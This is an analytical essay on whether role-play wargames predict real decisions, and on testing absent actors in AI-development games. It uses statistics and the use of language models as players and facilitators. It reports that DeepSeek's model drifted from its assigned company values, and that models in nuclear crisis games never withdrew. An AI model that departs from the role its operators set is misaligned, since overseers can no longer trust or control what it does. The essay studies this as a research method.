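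Thinking in terms of frequencies did not make forecasts more accurate. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. Their accuracy was 33 per cent, the same as for students who picked the most likely decision. Forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time, but were still much less accurate than the role-players.

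Green and Armstrong think unaided judgement does badly because a conflict has too many moves and countermoves to think through. In a labour dispute, for example, the union's second demand depends on the managers' first offer, which depends on what the managers thought the union would accept. If there are three plausible replies at each of four steps, the talks can go 81 ways. Research they cite found that people facing such a sequence treat their best guess about each early step as certain. Role-players don't have to forecast the managers' first offer, because the people playing the managers make one.

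Having a role also changes how people read the facts. In one experiment that Armstrong describes, people with the same data made substantially different forecasts depending on whether they had the role of cost analyst or market analyst. In another, pairs who learned their roles before reading about a law case reached different outcomes from pairs who learned them afterwards. A general who tries to think like the enemy has usually been reading reports in their own role for months, and that may already have affected how they interpret the facts.

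Role-play may not need an opponent to improve predictions. Green's first study included a sixth conflict, between a drug company and the users of one of its medicines, Panalba. All the role-players acted as members of the company's board, and nobody played the users or the regulator. They still predicted the real decision 76 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for unaided judgement. So part of the benefit may come from arguing as colleagues with a shared interest. If so, RAND's exercises with a single American committee may forecast the committee's own decisions better than their lack of an opponent suggests.

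But game theorists did better still on Panalba, at 84 per cent, without talking to anyone. Green suggests that the case suited them because the company was not negotiating with an opponent and behaved as a self-interested business. When a party's interest is that plain, a designer may be able to predict what it will do by careful reasoning, without recruiting a player.

### Criticisms of the experiments

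The case for role-play depends more on the number of conflicts than on the number of participants. A thousand more students acting out the nurses' strike would only make the result for that one dispute more precise. The evidence covers only eight or nine conflicts, and Green acknowledges that nobody can show they are typical.

Researchers may also be drawn to conflicts that ended surprisingly, which would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. The results show signs of this. Students did worse than guessing on the artists, the football players and the supermarket plan, so something about those conflicts misled them. Without these three, students' judgement averages 43 per cent and role-play 66 per cent. Role-play's advantage shrinks from 31 points to 23, which is still large.

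The lists of possible decisions may have helped too. For six of the eight conflicts, someone wrote the list after the conflict had ended, so it was certain to include the right answer. The other methods used the same lists, so the comparison between methods is fair, but a forecaster facing an unfinished conflict might be right less than 62 per cent of the time. Whoever wrote the descriptions also often knew the result. They could have emphasised the facts that turned out to matter, and role-players might have used such hints more than people who only read the descriptions.

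The researchers had expected role-play to do better and might have influenced the participants unintentionally. Armstrong considered this and argued that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists. The game theorists had volunteered, could take as long as they liked, and knew that Green would publish their names, while some of the role-players were students who might not have taken the exercise seriously. This is a fair answer about the participants, but Armstrong was hardly an independent judge. He had supplied four of the six conflicts and, with the editor's permission, had promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers.

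Armstrong also recalculated the averages without Panalba because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. This lowered the game theorists' score from 37 to 28 per cent and barely changed the role-play score. He had argued the year before that role-play suits interactions, so he had a principled reason to exclude Panalba, but doing so removed the only conflict in which game theorists had outscored role-play.

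The nearest thing to a replication is Green's own follow-up. Two commentaries had suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict, so he added three of the types on which game theorists had published predictions. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent on these, against 63 per cent for role-play. None of them appears to have built a formal model, so Green's results are evidence about their judgement and don't show how well their models would do. Armstrong called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green could still find no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, and a result this large deserves a test by people who doubt it.

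### Experts and novices as players

Many AI games have no participants who have worked for the Chinese government or run an AI laboratory. The experiments are somewhat reassuring on this point, because almost all the successful role-players were students with no experience of the conflicts they acted out. Armstrong also cites a 1977 review of political role-playing, which concluded that experts and novices produced similar results. He therefore thinks finding players who closely resemble the real parties is worthwhile only if it is cheap.

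Direct comparisons between different kinds of role-players are very small. Green cast ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, in two of the 22 groups that played the nurses' strike. They talked for an hour and a half, longer than the students, and neither group reached an agreement. When asked what would have happened eventually, both chose the real decision. For the steel investment, Green gave some of the leading roles in eight groups to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers. Five of those eight were right, as were five of the nine groups whose members he assigned at random.

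Expertise also did little to help people who forecast without role-playing. The specialists Green and Armstrong recruited were right 32 per cent of the time, and those with under five years' experience did slightly better than those with more. An adviser who knows China well may therefore be poor at predicting how a negotiation with China will end without role-playing it.

Playing a union or an employee well doesn't show that a student can play China as well as a Chinese official could, because most people have some idea of how a union bargains or why an employee resents her pay grade. The dispute between Iraq and Syria is a harder test, because students had to act for two military dictatorships that were massing troops on their border in 1975. Nine of the ten role-plays correctly ended with Syria releasing more water. But the real governments compromised, and students would probably prefer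 a compromise to a war whatever government they were playing. A conflict in which the real governments had chosen war would have been a better test of whether the students understood them. The same doubt applied to the American players from AI Safety Camp, who supported cooperation partly because they liked it.

Researchers do not know whether players should do what they themselves would do in the role or what they think the real person would do, and one study found that the choice can substantially change the outcome. Armstrong suggests running some sessions each way and having less confidence in the forecast if the results differ. For example, if players representing China accept a pause when they act as themselves but reject it when they imitate Chinese leaders, the result depends on a guess about those leaders.

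Experts may be more useful in preparing a game than in playing it. Someone has to describe the parties' aims, their history and what each could accept, preferably in about a page, since players cannot remember much more. Armstrong says this takes a good understanding of the situation and considerable effort. For the nurses' strike, the real negotiators helped prepare the material students used. Designers of an AI game could ask several specialists on China to write separate descriptions of the Chinese role, then give each description to different groups. This would take much less of the specialists' time than playing, and would show how much the outcome depended on which description the players read.

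### What the Vietnam games foresaw

The American government's Vietnam games of the 1960s, known as SIGMA, can be compared with what happened in the war. Armstrong describes a role-play from the period, probably one of these games, in which high-ranking officers tested the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail to achieve American aims, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing at all was best overall. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, and it failed.

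Johnson's choice tested the forecast's prediction about limited bombing, but no one can say whether the United States would have done better without bombing. No one knows how many of the officers already doubted the policy before they played. Green's experiments compare role-play with the judgement of people who did not play. The Vietnam game had no such comparison, so it may simply have given sceptical officers a chance to state their views.

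Still, the games correctly predicted the kind of thing role-play should be good at predicting. How much damage bombs do is a technical question, but whether a government gives in afterward is a decision, and in the games the communist side repeatedly refused to give in. Americans played that side and correctly judged how determined their real opponents would be, which counts somewhat against Levine's complaint that "ersatz people" make games worthless.

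The role-play would have been a bad forecast of US policy, since the officers found that not bombing was best and their own government bombed. Finding a good policy in a game is different from predicting that anyone will adopt it. It is easy to confuse the two in reports on AI games when players recommend a treaty at the end of a run.

Knowledge at Wharton blames the administration for ignoring the prediction. Businesses also ignore role-play predictions. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of competing generators before the government split up its remaining state-owned generating company in 1999. The executives ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about how companies would and should behave. A manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one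 person's recollection, but it illustrates a problem with the method. A role-play is most valuable when it contradicts what its sponsors believe, which is also when they are most likely to dismiss it as unrealistic.

### Elections with many players

The experiments had few parties in each conflict, so they give little guidance on games with dozens of players. Armstrong expects role-play to have less of an advantage in such games, because it is hard to reproduce the real situation when many parties hold different views. His evidence comes from Washington and Lee University, where students have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for president. Students represent states, interest groups and politicians, usually two or three months before the real convention. Up to 1984 they named the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests that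 had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times.

Two-thirds is a respectable score for picking one person from a field of politicians, but the students could read the polls, so their convention may have added no information beyond them. Even a large and detailed game should have to predict better than the simplest available forecast before anyone relies on it.

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, has her students replay the papal election of 1492 in a large role-play. In the real election, the cardinals chose Rodrigo Borgia, who became Alexander VI. Some students play cardinals and others play rulers or minor figures, and the role-play continues into the politics after the election. Palmer has said that much the same powerful cardinals become the serious contenders across her classes and that a major war follows, but that different classes elect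 different popes and the alliances in the war change. In reality, France invaded Italy in 1494, and the wars that followed lasted for decades.

The features that recur from game to game are those most closely tied to the starting position. Money, votes and armies are unequally divided at the start, so a minor cardinal rarely has a chance, and the great powers already have claims to fight over. Other features vary because they depend on who befriended or betrayed whom during play. If AI development games follow the same pattern, a result that recurs across many games, such as some country attacking the leader, deserves more weight than the details of a single game, such as China attacking California.

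Repetition can establish such a regularity within the game fairly quickly. If war broke out in all of ten independent runs, one could be 95 per cent confident that the game produces a war at least 74 per cent of the time, because at any lower rate ten wars in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). That confidence does not extend to the real world. Palmer knew when she designed the roles that a war had followed, so its recurrence every year may partly reflect her understanding of why it happened. She can at least compare her classes with what took place, and would have reason to revise the roles if they never produced anything like it, but the designer of an AI game has no such record.

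### From pay disputes to AI

Nobody has yet systematically checked the results of a game of AI development against later events. The timeline in Intelligence Rising was accurate, but it was the designers' guess, so its accuracy doesn't show that role-play predicts what real actors do.

Green and Armstrong's experiments apply best to the parts of an AI game that resemble the conflicts they studied. Two companies bargaining over a data centre, employees threatening to strike, and a government pressing a company to delay a model all involve a few people with familiar motives and a decision that must be made soon. In such cases, a dozen novices role-playing in separate groups may well predict the outcome better than a panel of experts.

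A whole game is much harder to predict than one decision. Suppose role-players are right 62 per cent of the time about each of three decisions, and each decision sets up the next. If their errors are independent, they will get all three right only 24 per cent of the time. The decisions in an AI game are also less clearly defined. Players of the nurses' strike chose from a list, but a list drawn up before the Singapore Agreement game would probably not have included Alphabet using an American exception to research human-level decision-making. Someone might have been able to forecast that a company would break the agreement, but without saying how.

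The outcome of a pay dispute is itself a decision, so once the managers and the union agree, nobody has to rule on whether the agreement worked. In an AI game, the facilitator still has to rule on whether a system is safe or an attack succeeds. Green's results are evidence only about the players' choices, so they don't support those rulings, even when the choices leading up to them are entirely realistic.

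An AI with unknown goals is even less like anything in the experiments. Students could play a union because they knew roughly what unions want, but the motives of Adler's AI had to be determined by rolling dice.

Organisers could start scoring the human decisions now. They could pick a dispute that the parties must settle within a few months, list the possible decisions in advance, and run about ten short sessions using two different descriptions of the dispute. Armstrong advises having each player record the result separately, in case they understood it differently, and using coders who don't know the study's purpose if anyone has to interpret it. A second group would forecast the decision from the same material without role-playing. If the two methods were equally accurate, role-play would do better in five disputes out of five only about 3 per cent of the time. The test would avoid the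 main weakness of the earlier experiments, because the organisers could not know the answers when they wrote the lists and descriptions.

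## How to test whether a missing actor matters

Models of contests and coalitions can help identify which absent actors are worth testing. The most direct test is to play the same scenario many times, include the actor in half the runs, and compare the outcomes with and without it.

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a developer of open-weight models could wreck an American and Chinese pause on AI research. The designer would recruit groups and draw lots to decide which ones play a version of the game that includes the developer. If groups could choose, the more experienced ones might prefer the more complicated version, and their experience could then explain any difference in the results. Every group would get the same briefing, rules and starting date.

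The organisers must also decide before the first run what counts as a wrecked pause. They might count a pause as wrecked if either government lets one of its own companies resume forbidden research within three turns. This definition leaves out research by the added developer, which could occur in only half the runs. If forbidden research by anyone counted, more pauses would count as wrecked in the runs with the developer, even if nobody else reacted to it.

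Adding an actor usually means adding a person, which could itself change the result. In the runs without the developer, the organisers could put that person on one of the government teams to keep the groups the same size.

### Letting the facilitator run the actor

Adding a player for the developer makes two changes at once. The developer now exists in the game's world, and a person now makes its decisions. A third version of the game, in which the facilitator runs the developer, separates the two. These invented figures show how often the pause might collapse in each version, and what a designer could conclude:

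| Developer absent | Facilitator runs it | A player runs it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 60% | The developer matters, but the facilitator can run it |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | The developer needs a player |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | The facilitator makes the developer more dangerous than players do |

The last result would be a reason for caution about games in which the facilitator already decides what such developers do, as the facilitator did for OpenAI and Sony in the Singapore Agreement game.

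### How many runs it takes

Suppose the pause really collapses in 30 per cent of runs without the developer and 60 per cent with it. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent "power") and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p* is their average, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

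(1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the test needs 42 runs per condition, or 84 in all. At 12 people and six hours a run, that is about 6,000 person-hours. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in just under four years, so at their pace the test would take more than seven years. A two-hour format would reduce the total to about 2,000 person-hours. Adding the version in which the facilitator runs the developer would raise the total by half.

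Smaller effects take many more runs to detect: about 163 per condition for a rise from 30 to 45 per cent, nearly four times as many as for a rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

A test with ten runs per condition would often be inconclusive. If the pause collapsed in three of the ten runs without the developer and six of the ten with it, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. A very large effect can show up in fewer runs. If the pause survived all five runs without the developer and collapsed in all five with it, chance would produce such a complete split less than 1 per cent of the time.

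Organisers can therefore identify a decisive actor with fairly few runs, but showing that an actor is marginal is much harder. Even if the pause collapsed in 30 per cent of 42 runs with the actor and 30 per cent of 42 runs without it, the true rates could still plausibly differ by up to 20 percentage points. A few runs that went the same way without an actor are very weak evidence for leaving it out.

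### Runs that share a facilitator

These calculations treat every game as independent, but games with the same facilitator tend to resemble each other. The correlation *r* measures this resemblance. It is 0 if sharing a facilitator makes no difference and 1 if all of one facilitator's games end the same way. If each facilitator runs *m* games, the effective number of independent games is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

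If three facilitators had split the 43 games of Intelligence Rising evenly, each would have run about 14. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 5, so the 43 games would provide as much information as about nine independent ones. Running more games with the same three facilitators would hardly help, because at this correlation their games could never provide more information than ten independent ones (3/0.3).

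Facilitators' beliefs distort a comparison less if every facilitator runs both versions equally often. A facilitator who thinks all pauses will fail will make them collapse in both versions, so the bias largely cancels out. But a belief that open-weight developers are especially dangerous affects only the runs that include one, so that bias remains.

### A randomised crisis game

CSIS, the research institute that ran the Taiwan games, has used random assignment with human players. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a rival nuclear power, over Green's small ally, Orange State.

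The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but only one group learned how extensively Purple used AI in its military and government. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Purple then attacked Orange, and in the last round it struck Green as well.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how forcefully they first responded, which parts of Purple's military networks they wanted to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose more aggressive conventional attacks, and this difference was statistically significant. They argued that a strong response would prevent a wider war.

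The lack of other differences is weak evidence that knowledge of AI has no effect. With about 15 players in each group, a test of this kind could reliably detect a rise from 30 per cent to about 80 per cent, but not a much smaller one. The players also discussed their choices with the others in the room, so the 29 players provided fewer than 29 independent observations. The one positive result needs caution too, because the report makes at least six comparisons. Even if nothing had any effect, six independent comparisons would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players.

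The exercise varied information, not the number of actors, but organisers could still copy its random assignment and nearly identical briefings. They should be more careful about copying its scripted opponent, Purple, whose moves were fixed in advance to make the players' choices easier to compare. In a test of the open-weight developer, a scripted China would keep to the pause or break it whatever the developer did, so the test would miss any effect the developer had by frightening China.

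### Language models as cheap players

Language models could make thousands of runs affordable. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the cost of a typical American government wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It suggests using models to play people who are hard to recruit, such as Chinese or Russian nationals with government connections. Small games often lack these actors.

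An early comparison of language models with people gave mixed results. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts play a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 21 teams. They then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight.

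A model used to test a missing actor needs to react to changes in the game much as people do, but it doesn't need to attack exactly as often. Lamparth and colleagues found fairly encouraging results when they varied three features of the crisis. China's attitude affected the decisions of both people and models, and the training of an American crew affected neither. The accuracy of a new AI weapon clearly affected the models, while the human teams showed only a tendency in the same direction.

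But the models could not represent different kinds of people. When the experimenters described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the experimenters instructed them to discuss their differences. If a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath alike, it may also play Brazil and Japan alike. Adding either country would then show only the effect of adding another copy of the model.

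Newer models still differ from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus that American students had used in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about the Arctic. The models made the same choices as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

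Part of the fall in agreement may have occurred because the simulation where models and students agreed most, about an American wildfire, had only one round and so isn't in the second-round figures. The comparison also doesn't show how often another group of students would have agreed with the first. Still, a model that departs from human choices after one round is a doubtful substitute for human players in a game with six or eight rounds.

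Solopova and colleagues also found that the models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. But *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) suggests that models don't make every game too peaceful. In its 21 nuclear crisis games, no model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced their level of violence. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. These are few games, and the crises differed in other ways, but they suggest that a designer can't correct for the models' bias by assuming that they are always too friendly or always too aggressive.

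If adding an actor also lengthens or rearranges the prompt, the new prompt could cause a difference that looks like the actor's influence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests models in AI development races with two to five players. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at keeping track of the game or calculating what a choice was worth. Presenting the possible responses differently could change the models' later actions even though the rules stayed the same.

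### From two models to three

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to directly testing the effect of an added actor. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a simple game about war. In each period, every player chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacked. Peace was a better result for every player than attacking each other.

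War broke out in 65 per cent of the two-player games and 81 per cent of the three-player games. Each figure comes from 80 games, 20 for each of four models, which is almost twice as many as the calculation above requires.

But a third player adds another chance for someone to attack. If two players decide independently and 65 per cent of their games end in war, each attacks in about 41 per cent of games. Three such players would go to war in 79 per cent of games (1 − 0.59³), even though none was more aggressive than before. This would explain nearly all of the increase.

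But the players' decisions were not independent. About half the wars between two players began with both attacking at once, whereas independent decisions would produce about a quarter. The extra player alone therefore probably explains less of the increase than this calculation suggests. Chupilkin also reports that the models' private reasoning shifted towards vulnerability and striking first when there were three players. Comparing how often each player attacked in the first period would help to separate a change in behaviour from the effect of having more players who could attack.

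Chupilkin does not claim that the result applies directly to states. Organisers can use models to help choose which actors to test with people, but they should first check that the models reproduce a difference found in earlier human games. If adding Brazil has no effect in a thousand model runs, that may be because the models predict a Brazilian government's behaviour poorly.

### A model in the empty seat

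Organisers can also let people play most of the actors and use a model for the one they can't recruit. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University used ChatGPT to play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports how ChatGPT performed.

The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, stopped exports of Arctic oil, protested at the United Nations and staged video footage to make Norway look like the aggressor. A background variable could not have divided the attachés as these moves did. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument.

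Four outside specialists on Russia reviewed the game. They and the attachés found the model's Russia coherent but too rational and predictable. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took the kind of disproportionate risk they associated with the Kremlin. The instructions probably caused some of this caution, because they included a penalty for escalation. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia does not send there.

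A model can also drift from the role that the game's designers described. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, four AI companies compete, and a model from each company plays its own developer. DeepSeek's model consistently made its company more transparent and democratic, contrary to its assigned values. The designers are not sure why. If DeepSeek were the actor under test, they could mistake this drift for evidence that a Chinese company makes cooperation easier.

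The George Mason game had no version with a human playing Russia, so it can't show how much the choice of player mattered. Organisers could randomly assign a person or a model to play Russia and compare how NATO responds. If NATO responded similarly to both, the organisers would have some reason to use the model in later games about the same kind of crisis.

### Models as facilitators

A model can also run the game. Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes, has built a tool called grim, which players use through Telegram. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* explains that when a player acts, one set of model calls lists possible outcomes with probabilities and picks one at random. A "game master" model then adds that outcome to the story. Sentinel hopes such tools will allow 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames. It also suggests adding models as expert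 players.

Using the same model in every run removes differences between human facilitators, but the model may rule differently on the same action. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this with 378 actions from nine games. Players stated how likely an action was to work, and the adjudicator set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach. When a model judged the action again, the die roll stayed the same. In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The action succeeded under the written rules but failed when a model judging freely set a higher target.

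A second judgement changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when models could adjust a target that the rules had set, and 14 to 16 per cent when they set the target themselves. If a plan depends on four rulings, the chance that at least one will change is 48 per cent when each has a 15 per cent chance of changing, and 19 per cent when each has a 5 per cent chance. Organisers who use a model as facilitator should therefore give it rules to start from.

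A panel of four models reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the written rules had produced, but the total number of successes rose by only eight. This suggests that success rates over many runs are more reliable than the story of any one run. Epstein measured only how consistent the rulings were, which would not reveal whether a model made the same mistake about open-weight developers in every run.

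### Cheaper checks

Organisers who can't run a game 84 times can vary who plays a single role. When the game reaches the open-weight developer's main decision, they could give ten people in separate rooms the same written description of the situation and ask each to decide for the developer. At half an hour each, this takes five person-hours. If all ten choose to continue the developer's research, a facilitator can probably make that decision in later games. If they disagree, the organisers can ask the other players how they would respond to each choice. The developer should have its own player if those responses would lead to different endings.

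Another option is to replay a game from its turning point. New players could take over the Singapore Agreement game just after the signing, with a person playing OpenAI in half the replays. If each replay took an hour and a half, 84 replays with 12 people each would take about 1,500 person-hours, a quarter of the time needed for full games. The organisers would need a good record of each actor's resources and secrets. The replays would show whether OpenAI could change what happened after the signing, but not whether its presence would have led to a different agreement.

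Absent stakeholders can also review the record of a finished game. Specialists on Russia who reviewed the George Mason game noticed that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was missing because ChatGPT's instructions had left it out. These reviewers were not Russian officials, but organisers of many AI development games could ask the real parties. A chipmaker's manager or a Brazilian diplomat could read the record in an hour or two and mark where their organisation would have acted differently.

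Reviewers may overestimate their own importance, especially if they know how the game ended. The organisers could give them the record one turn at a time and ask for a specific action each time. They could then describe that action to the people who played the other actors and ask how they would have responded. If none of them would have changed course, there is little reason to run the full test.
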